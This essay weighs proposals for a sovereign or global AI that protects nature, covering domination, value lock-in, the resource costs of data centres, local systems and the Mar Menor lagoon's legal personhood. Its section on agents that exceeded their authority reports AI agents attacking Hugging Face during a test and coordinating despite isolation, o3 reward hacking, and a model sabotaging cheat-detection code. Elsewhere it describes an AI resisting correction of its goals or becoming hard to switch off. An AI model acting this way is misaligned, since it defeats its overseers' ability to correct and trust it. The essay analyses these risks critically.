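In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said of a future in which computers had taken control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many researchers who take this danger seriously try to ensure that such computers would be kind to us. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) that kindness is not enough.

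He relies on a theory of freedom that the philosopher Philip Pettit developed from the republican tradition. Many people think you are free if nobody stops you from doing what you want. Republicans ask for more. Imagine a slave with an easy-going owner who never gives him an order. Nobody interferes with the slave, but he isn't free, because the owner could start giving orders tomorrow. According to Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that:

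1. it is able to interfere
2. on an arbitrary basis
3. in choices that the other is in a position to make.

One party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily, which means that nothing forces it to respect the other's interests as the other sees them. A tax inspector interferes with people but doesn't necessarily dominate them, because they can appeal to a court or vote for a different government. Nobody could appeal against a sovereign AI, so by this definition it would dominate everyone, however well it behaved.

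Sparrow argues that a friendly AI that interfered only in our interests would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one. He accepts that AI can be useful when humans decide what they want and the AI carries it out. But he thinks a government's power is compatible with freedom only if citizens can check it, in the last resort by overthrowing the government. People who worry about superintelligence generally assume that no one could overthrow it.

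Designers might instead try to build an AI that would never want to harm us. Sparrow answers that it could still harm us if it wanted to, so we would depend on its wishes. For us to remain free, he argues, the AI would have to be incapable of acting against our interests. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and warns that making its motives permanent would also make permanent its idea of what our interests are.

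This sets a very high standard for freedom. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), the philosopher Thomas Simpson objected that a person's fellow citizens could always subjugate her if enough of them joined together. If others' mere ability to interfere makes us unfree, nobody has ever been free. A republican can answer that millions of citizens would find it hard to organise, whereas a sovereign AI would not need anyone's agreement. The difference is large, though only one of degree.

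Freedom also isn't the only thing that matters. If a sovereign AI could end hunger, many hungry people might accept it as their master, and it would be odd to call that a philosophical mistake. Sparrow admits that in some circumstances we should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets, though he thinks we should see this as a threat and not a promise. His argument shows that a sovereign would have a serious drawback even if it worked perfectly. The argument does not count against an adviser, and it counts against a manager only if people can't really overrule the manager.

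### Would animals lose their freedom too?

Sparrow writes that "to be a pet is to be enslaved", but he doesn't discuss what this implies for pets. Farmers seem to dominate hens. A hen can choose where to nest and when to bathe in dust, and a farmer can stop her from doing either without considering what she wants. If an AI took over the farm, the hen would only change masters. If it then opened her cage, she would have more freedom than before.

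Domination may also matter less to a hen. The philosopher Alasdair Cochrane argued in *Do Animals Have an Interest in Liberty?* (2009) that most animals have no interest in liberty for its own sake, although captivity often harms them by making them suffer. Some of the harms that Sparrow mentions, such as flattering those in power and struggling to plan one's life around a master's moods, depend on understanding one's position, and a hen in a comfortable barn doesn't worry about what the farmer may decide next year.

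But hens depend on humans to contest farmers' decisions for them, as Californian voters did when they banned eggs from caged hens. Nobody could do this if a sovereign AI decided that cages were acceptable. So although the objection from domination is a weak argument about the hen's own freedom, it is a stronger reason to worry that humans would be unable to correct mistakes made by whoever controls her.

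Wild animals could lose their independence under a global AI. Humans affect cod by catching them and warming the sea, but don't manage their daily lives. An AI that could direct every shoal would have power over vast numbers of creatures now largely beyond human control. People who value wildness would object to this even if the cod did well.

### Mistakes that last for ever

Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values governs the future and can no longer be corrected. A sovereign AI could cause it just by pursuing its goal well. If its goal is to maximise total welfare with a weight of zero for fish, raising that weight would lead it to spend resources on fish. Those resources would be wasted by the standard of its present goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

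People have often been badly wrong about who can suffer. Until the 1980s, many surgeons operated on newborn babies with little or no pain relief, partly because they believed babies hardly felt pain. Doctors changed their practice after researchers produced better evidence and parents complained. If a sovereign AI had taken its values from medical opinion in 1970, the evidence and complaints might have made no difference.

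Most current estimates of animals' moral weights are much less secure than medical opinion was. Suppose an AI gives fish too little weight. If people have a 5 per cent chance each year of finding and correcting the mistake, it will last about 20 years on average. If nobody can correct it and the AI governs for 10,000 years, the mistake will do 500 times as much harm, even if the number of fish never grows. Lock-in therefore makes it much more important to get the weights right before the AI starts governing, which is also when we know least about them.

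An AI that could change its mind would avoid many mistakes. Yudkowsky wanted his machine to treat its goals as hypotheses, and coherent extrapolated volition allows people's values to develop. But designers would still have to tell the AI what counts as a good reason for changing its goals. If it learns only from extrapolated humans, and they turn out not to care about fish, further reflection won't help the fish. If instead anyone could persuade it to change its goals, people who profit from fishing could too.

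An expiry date, such as the 200 years Goertzel proposed for his Nanny, would limit how long the AI could rule, but it would not undo what the AI had already done. If the AI drained most marshes because it believed insects had miserable lives, and then learned that they enjoyed their lives, it could change its policy but could not easily bring back the lost species.

A better reply from supporters is that refusing to build the AI can also make mistakes permanent. Humans are already driving species extinct, and a future dictator might use ordinary AI to permanently impose his values on the world. Someone who is confident that cages are wrong might also want an AI to ban them forever, just as many constitutions make it very difficult to bring back slavery. Locking in a few simple prohibitions that we understand well is reasonable, but it is much less reasonable to lock in a complete set of moral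 weights from shrimps to people, since hardly anyone would claim to know what those should be.

### Agents that exceeded their authority

Even an AI with good goals would be dangerous if it ignored the limits on its power. In 2026, developers had trouble keeping systems far less powerful than a sovereign within such limits. OpenAI acknowledged in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that in July, AI agents it was testing for hacking skills had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them.

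METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported similar behaviour in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). When it asked OpenAI's o3 to write a faster program, the model wrote one that looked up the answer the scoring software had already worked out. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025), Anthropic researchers let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks. The model then began to misbehave in other ways, and sometimes sabotaged code meant to detect cheating.

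The behaviour of o1 and o3 does not seem to have been aimed at hurting anyone. This makes it more relevant to a friendly AI, because an agent can exceed its authority in pursuit of a harmless goal. An AI that managed fisheries to protect cod might disable boats in waters where no government had given it authority. Such actions could cause trouble even if they were rare. If a global AI made a million decisions a day and exceeded its authority in one in a million, it would do so about once a day.

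In defence of the developers, o1 had been told to hack as part of a test, on a system that people had set up badly. Cheating rates also vary widely between tests. METR found that o3 cheated in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of tasks but under 1 per cent at another. In each of these cases people noticed what the model had done, which suggests human oversight still works.

But people can't count the cases they missed. A test is also easy to stop because nobody depends on it for food or water. People would hesitate much longer before switching off an AI that ran the world's dams and fishing fleets, and they might be right to, since a sudden stop could do great damage. Such an AI can therefore become very hard to overrule without resisting its operators.

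McDougal's planetary brain would be even harder to control, because nobody would have designed it as a whole. He writes that humanity has started a process "that we ultimately cannot hope to control", though he hopes we can influence it for the better. In *Pull the Gaia one, it's got bells*, a review of McDougal's book, Hawkins worries that such a mind might be as opaque and unaccountable as the economic system it replaced.

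### Could its computers do more harm than good?

A global AI would need data centres, which use electricity, water and land. The International Energy Agency (2025), in *Energy and AI*, estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's total, and expected this to rise to about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. These figures cover all data centres, including those that store photographs and run online shops. The agency put their water use at about 560 billion litres a year, mostly for generating the electricity rather than cooling the computers.

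There is no reliable global figure for the land data centres occupy, but a single site can cover several square kilometres. Meta is building one on about 9 square kilometres of former farmland in Louisiana. Generating the power may take much more land. If a square kilometre of solar panels produces 90 gigawatt-hours a year, supplying all the data centres of 2024 would take about 4,600 square kilometres. That is a large area, though only about a ten-thousandth of the world's farmland.

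A system meant to protect ecosystems would harm them on balance if its computers did more damage than it prevented. For carbon dioxide, we can write its net benefit as:

B = S × (1 − r) − C

Here S is the emissions the AI would save if nobody changed their behaviour in response, r (which economists call the rebound effect) is the share of this saving that people cancel by consuming more, and C is the AI's own emissions. If the AI used as much electricity as all the data centres of 2024, C would be about 180 million tonnes, or half a per cent of the world's emissions from burning fuel. To reduce emissions overall, the AI would have to save more than half a per cent of those emissions if there were no rebound, and more than 2.5 per cent if the rebound were 80 per cent. If the rebound were 100 per cent or more, no saving would be enough.

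Pérez-Ortiz's figures for driverless cars show how much this can matter. If such cars emit 21 per cent less per mile, driving about 27 per cent more cancels the saving. She cites estimates that households would drive between 2 and 47 per cent more. At the low end, emissions from driving would fall by about 19 per cent, and at the high end they would rise by about 16 per cent.

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), the economist Daniel O'Neill, Vrizzi and their colleagues worry about the same effect across the whole economy. They report that over 80 per cent of studies describe AI's effects on the environment as positive, but that most of these look at AI as a tool for solving particular problems and ignore its wider effects. They expect that if AI made the economy grow explosively, the extra production would outweigh any gains in efficiency. Most of the danger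 to ecosystems would then come from what people did with AI, and much less from the computers that ran it.

O'Neill and colleagues would limit the rebound by capping total resource use. An AI adviser could only recommend such a cap, but a sovereign AI could impose one. Giving the AI more power therefore weakens the objection about resource use but strengthens Sparrow's. People who choose an adviser to avoid having a master may have to accept that growth will cancel some of the good it does.

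A carbon total also leaves out local damage. If a data centre takes water from a small river during a drought, the fish there die even if the AI saves many more fish elsewhere. A sovereign AI would have to judge for itself whether its next data centre justified the loss of the marsh it would be built on, and no one could stop it if it overestimated its own usefulness.

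## Could the benefits be had without a single global AI?

Supporters of a global AI want it to find out what is happening to the planet, speak for beings without a vote, make countries cooperate and guard against worse machines. Not all of these jobs obviously require one system with power over everything. People might do some of them with ordinary AI tools, local systems that each look after one place, human guardians who can go to court on behalf of a lagoon, or a powerful AI that has to obey one modest rule.

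### Tools that leave people in charge

Pérez-Ortiz would have developers begin by working out how "wicked" a problem is. She borrows a scheme that sorts problems by whether experts understand the system and whether people agree about the aim, and gives an example of each combination:

| | People agree about the aim | People disagree about the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Experts understand the system | Turning wind turbines to produce the most energy | Using cameras and AI to direct patrols against poachers |
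| Experts don't understand it | Predicting how a restored coral reef will respond | Using AI to run farms |

Ordinary AI methods are good enough for the turbines. When people disagree about the aim, Pérez-Ortiz wants developers to show the trade-offs instead of hiding them in a single score. Suppose patrol plan A saves 30 elephants a year but leads rangers to stop 200 innocent villagers, plan B saves 25 and leads them to stop 40, and plan C saves 20 and leads them to stop 60. Plan C is worse than B in both respects, so the AI can discard it. The AI should then leave people to choose between A and B, because that choice depends on how they weigh saving more elephants against stopping fewer innocent villagers.

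Where experts don't understand the system, she favours plans that avoid disaster over plans that do best on average. One method is to minimise the largest regret, meaning the gap between what a plan achieves and what the best plan would have achieved. Suppose a team can plant a reef with delicate corals, hardy corals or a mixture, and scores the results like this:

| | Slight warming | Severe warming | Largest regret |
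|---|---|---|---|
| Delicate corals | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Mixture | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Hardy corals | 2 | 8 | 8 |

An AI that gave slight warming an 80 per cent chance and maximised the average would plant only delicate corals, because their average is 0.8 × 10 = 8, compared with 5.8 for the mixture. If its forecast was wrong, the reef would die. An AI that followed the rule about regret would plant the mixture, which does tolerably well either way.

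Farming needs care both for individual fields and for agriculture as a whole. A drone that reduces pesticide use in one field could still lead to more pesticide use overall. Pérez-Ortiz points out that most small farmers can't get such technology, so it may help large single-crop farms, which depend on heavy pesticide use, take over more land.

Her most detailed example is poaching. Developers usually judge anti-poaching systems by how many poachers they detect or how efficiently rangers patrol. But poachers may respond by moving elsewhere or becoming more violent. The cameras also record local people, including some who hunt for food, and people who feel watched stop cooperating with rangers. Donors like results they can count, so money may shift from village-run projects to patrols. Attacks on rangers by armed poachers become a reason to arm the rangers more heavily.

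A team that followed her method would map these effects before building anything, and measure trust and violence as well as poaching. It might compare the AI with hiring more rangers, and agree in advance to withdraw the AI if, say, villagers reported poachers half as often.

Researchers have documented these effects of armed conservation extensively, but Pérez-Ortiz doesn't show that her method would have prevented them. She hypothesizes that AI systems built for narrow aims are more likely to worsen unstable systems than improve them, and accepts that this would be false if AI systems built her way did no better than others.

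Tools of this kind could provide much of the knowledge people want from a global AI. They also carry much less risk of domination or lock-in, because people can withdraw them. However, they can't enforce anything. For example, if fertiliser from seven countries is killing the sea they share, a tool can show them the cause but can't fine a country that refuses to pay for a solution.

### A reserve that runs itself

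Local AI systems could have real power without having it everywhere. In 2017 the landscape architect Bradley Cantrell, the historian Laura Martin and the ecologist Erle Ellis imagined a "wildness creator", an AI that would look after a wild place without human help. *Designing Autonomy* (2017), Inhabiting the Anthropocene's commentary on their paper, quotes their definition of a system that would sense and alter its surroundings, strengthen the influence of other species, counter "all forms of human influence" and learn for itself how best to do this. The journalist Ed Yong writes in *Artificial Intelligence* that it might block out artificial light, redirect water, destroy litter or send drones to kill invasive species.

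The three researchers don't recommend building one, and Cantrell told Yong that the paper was partly tongue-in-cheek. They worried that people who look after wild places shape them to human taste. Australian scientists, for example, have developed underwater robots that recognise crown-of-thorns starfish on the Great Barrier Reef and kill them by injection. The starfish eat coral, but they are native to the reef, and Ellis finds it "a little disturbing" to kill large numbers of animals automatically in the name of protecting nature. He wonders whether a machine that learned its own methods might find better ones that people would never think of.

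A machine might well find better methods, but people would still have to give it an aim, and "counter human influence" is a strange aim. People drained the land at the Oostvaardersplassen, built the fence and brought in the cattle. An AI that took this aim literally would have to remove the cattle and the fence, let the water back in, and then remove itself, because it is also a human influence.

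A more sensible aim would have to specify what the place should be like. The commentary asks whether the AI could kill members of a species that was becoming too common, and whether it should protect rare species, common ones or the services people get from nature. *'New Wilderness' Requires Algorithmic Transparency* (Galaz and Mouazen, 2017), a reply to Cantrell and his colleagues, points out that choosing among such goals always involves values, which is one reason to want the algorithms to be open to inspection.

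The commentary also suggests that wild species might evolve in response to the machine, and even evolve ways to manipulate it. In rice fields, barnyard grass has evolved to look like young rice because farmers pulled up the plants that looked different. An AI that removed every plant it recognised as a weed would likewise favour weeds it failed to recognise. The reserve would gradually fill with plants adapted to the machine, and would no longer be wild in the usual sense.

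Eric Higgs, who studies ecology and philosophy at the University of Victoria, has a more practical objection. He told Yong that conservationists have learned the hard way that they can protect nature only if people are invested in caring for it, and that the wildness creator conflicts with this. If the government later wanted to build a motorway through the reserve, perhaps nobody would know the place well enough to object.

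A local system at least confines its mistakes. If it misjudges the weeds in one valley, people can see what went wrong by comparing that valley with the next. But it can't keep out a warming climate or fertiliser carried in by a river, and neighbouring systems could fall into the same trap as the seven countries.

### One system or a hundred?

The case for local systems sounds like the advice not to put all your eggs in one basket, but it is weaker than it first appears. Suppose there are 100 regions, each with its own AI, and each AI has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a decade. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is:

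1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Suppose 100 regions could each have their own AI system or all share one, and any system has a 1 per cent chance of failing. If the shared system fails, it fails everywhere. The average number of regions lost is one under either arrangement (100 × 0.01 with separate systems, 0.01 × 100 with a shared one). If losing ten regions is exactly ten times as bad as losing one, there is no reason to prefer either arrangement.

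But losing every region is probably more than 100 times as bad as losing one. If wolves die out in one region, they can return from the others, and people there can import food while the land recovers. If every region fails at once, nothing is left to recover from, so the harm may be irreversible. We can represent this crudely by letting the harm grow with the square of the number of regions that fail together, so that ten failures are 100 times as bad as one:

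| | Average regions lost | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that all fail | Average harm, if it grows with the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 1 | 1% | 1% | 100 |
| 100 independent systems | 1 | 63% | practically zero | 2 |
| 100 systems with a shared flaw | 1 | 40% | 0.5% | 51 |

On this assumption, 100 independent systems do about one-fiftieth as much harm on average as a single system. The advantage disappears if the harm is irreversible but purely local. If each region has a snail species that lives nowhere else, each failure permanently wipes out one species, and the losses simply add up.

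Having many systems also lets people learn from mistakes. Without learning, they should expect about ten regional failures in a century. If they learned enough each decade to halve the risk in the next, they should expect about two. People could also learn from a single system's small mistakes, but a mistake that ruined every region would leave them nowhere to apply what they had learned.

Supporters of a single system can reply that developers would take much more care over it. If they put all the effort they would have spread over 100 systems into one, they might reduce its chance of failure from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. If harm adds up, the single system would cause a tenth as much harm on average as the independent systems. If harm grows with the square, its average harm would fall to 10, still five times that of the independent systems.

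In the bottom row of the table, the failures aren't independent. Each system still has a 1 per cent chance of failing, but about half of that chance comes from a flaw in a model they all share, which would make them all fail at once. The average harm rises from 2 to 51, so about half the advantage over a single system is lost.

Many separate AIs could still fail together. Pérez-Ortiz warns that when people rely on the same models and datasets, local failures can spread. A few companies develop most of the leading models, so 100 governments that each bought an AI to manage their forests could easily end up with copies of two or three. Systems could also influence one another directly, as OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents did when hundreds of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. To get the full benefit of having many systems, governments would have to buy different models, train them on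 different data and limit contact between them, although countries that share a sea need their systems to exchange information.

### A lagoon that can go to court

The Mar Menor, on the south-east coast of Spain, is Europe's largest saltwater lagoon. It covers 135 square kilometres, and rain drains into it from more than 1,500 square kilometres of land, much of it now used for intensive vegetable farming. About ten years ago, nitrates from the farms helped microalgae turn its clear water into what people called a "green soup". In October 2019 thousands of fish, crabs and eels washed up dead, and something similar happened in 2021. *La naturaleza como sujeto de derecho* (la diaria, 2026) reports that the lagoon lost 85 per cent of its underwater animals in five years, although it had had several kinds of official protection since the 1990s.

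More than 600,000 people then signed a petition to make the lagoon a legal person, and the Spanish parliament passed the law in September 2022. Lorente (2026) explains in *El Mar Menor llega al banquillo como víctima* that the lagoon now has rights to protection, conservation and restoration, and can demand repair as a victim. Anybody may go to court on its behalf. It also has official human guardians and a tax number, and may get a bank account, according to Teleamazonas' *El Mar Menor como ‘víctima’* (2026).

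The first criminal case with the lagoon as an injured party was due in court in May 2026. Prosecutors accused the head of two farming companies of running desalination machines without permission between 2015 and 2017 and dumping the waste underground, from which it reached the lagoon. Europa Press' *El Mar Menor ejerce este miércoles por primera vez su personalidad jurídica* puts the waste at 162,345 cubic metres, with 168 milligrams of nitrates per litre. That comes to about 27 tonnes of nitrates.

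Experts valued the damage at €506,137. The prosecutors wanted the money paid to the state, while the groups representing the lagoon wanted it paid to the lagoon, with the guardians deciding how to spend it. The difference matters because a government can spend compensation on something else. But the sum is less than a thousandth of the €675 million in the government's plan to restore the lagoon.

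The results so far are modest. By December 2026 the lagoon had only partly recovered, the state had carried out about a quarter of its plan, and an independent evaluation had only just begun (Piñero (2026), in *Mar Menor*). The authorities have failed to enforce the lagoon's rights, according to ECOticias' *El Mar Menor tiene derechos desde 2022* (2026). Nobody can yet say how much of the recovery the law caused, because the government might have spent the same money without it.

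The lagoon's legal status is also weaker outside Spain. The European Court of Human Rights said in October 2026 that the lagoon can't be a victim under the European Convention on Human Rights because it is neither a person nor a group of people (El País, *El Tribunal de Estrasburgo aclara*, 2026). If the nitrates came from another country, the guardians might have much more trouble stopping them.

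Guardianship nevertheless provides some of the representation that supporters of a global AI want, without giving anyone much power. A guardian who misjudges what the lagoon needs can lose in court, and parliament can change the law. Guardianship also doesn't require settling whether Cahen was right that ecosystems have no interests, since companies have rights in court too and nobody thinks they feel anything.

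### Should an AI speak for the lagoon?

Korecki thinks that human representatives of nature have their own interests, and that nobody can be sure how well they serve the animals or ecosystems they represent. He suggests giving the job to language models and supplying them with the country's laws and up-to-date information about the place.

Such a model could read every application for a new well or greenhouse around the Mar Menor and compare it with the latest nitrate readings, which a few volunteers could never do. Spanish law lets anyone defend the lagoon, so a person could already bring a case that an AI had helped to prepare. The farming companies could also use AI, so the lagoon might gain little in court. It would probably gain more from an AI detecting illegal wells that nobody had looked for.

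It is less clear that a model would be impartial. Someone has to train it and write its instructions, and current models are very sensitive to instructions. One model went around a pig when its instructions mentioned morality but often crushed it when they didn't. A government that wanted new greenhouses could appoint an AI spokesperson that sounded devoted to the lagoon but seldom objected to anything. People can at least ask a human guardian who pays her.

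An AI spokesperson would also have to decide what restoring the lagoon means. In the 1970s engineers widened a channel between the Mar Menor and the Mediterranean. The lagoon became less salty, and new species moved in. Restoring it could mean returning it to its state in the 1960s, or only to the clear water people remember from before the green soup. A model could be used to predict how each choice would affect the fish and seahorses, but the lagoon has no preference to report. The AI would work better as an assistant to human guardians, who could make this choice in public and change their minds.

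### A powerful AI with one rule

Korecki's rule that AI should not harm the biosphere could apply to an AI of any capability. If people gave a superintelligence this rule, they could postpone harder decisions, such as what to do about predators and how much an insect counts. The AI would not need moral weights for different species, and people who knew more could make those decisions later, while the world still had its forests.

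How well this would work depends on whether the machine only has to avoid doing harm itself or must also stop others from doing it. If it only has to avoid doing harm, it would refuse to plan the clearing of a rainforest but would not stop people from clearing it. It would also have no duty to stop an unfriendly AI, though stopping one was Goertzel's main reason for wanting a Nanny. If it must stop others, it needs power over loggers, navies and AI laboratories everywhere, which is the kind of control people were trying to avoid.

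Korecki calls modern industrial farming inherently harmful to the biosphere, and doubts that optimising it, even in ways that seem green, would help in the long run. Applied strictly to farming, the rule would stop an AI from helping farmers near the Mar Menor to use less fertiliser, even though that help would be good for the lagoon. The designers could instead compare outcomes with and without the AI's help. The AI could then advise the farmers, but it could also help a company to clear 90 hectares of forest if the company would otherwise have cleared 100.

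Korecki also counts a harm only if it significantly reduces what the biosphere can support or become. A ten-hectare field is about one part in 480 million of the world's farmland, so no single field is significant, and an AI that judged fields one at a time would permit them all. If it judged all farming together, it would have to forbid farming, and billions of people would starve. Because the rule doesn't determine how much farming to allow, people would have to set limits, such as a minimum share of natural habitat in every square kilometre.

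The rule doesn't require the AI to prevent natural extinctions. Suppose lava is about to cover the only valley where a certain snail lives, and the AI could easily move a few hundred snails to safety. The AI didn't cause the eruption, so it may stand by. Many people would accept this, since species died out long before there were humans. They would be much less happy if the AI let an asteroid hit the Earth when it could have deflected it, because it had no duty to act.

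Designers could add a duty to prevent huge losses that nearly everyone would regard as terrible. This seems sensible, and would cover the asteroid but not the snail. However, it would give the AI the kind of positive aim Korecki wanted to avoid, and his idea of future possibilities would not be enough to define that aim. The asteroid that killed most of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago destroyed many possible futures, but it also allowed mammals to spread, and without it we probably wouldn't exist.

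The rule would also block some of the choices it was supposed to leave open. After a century of study, people might decide to alter wolves to eat plants, or to wipe out the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Either plan might count as harm to the biosphere, and a sovereign AI enforcing the rule would then prevent it. Designers could allow a large majority of countries to change the rule, but the same majority could then vote to clear the forests.
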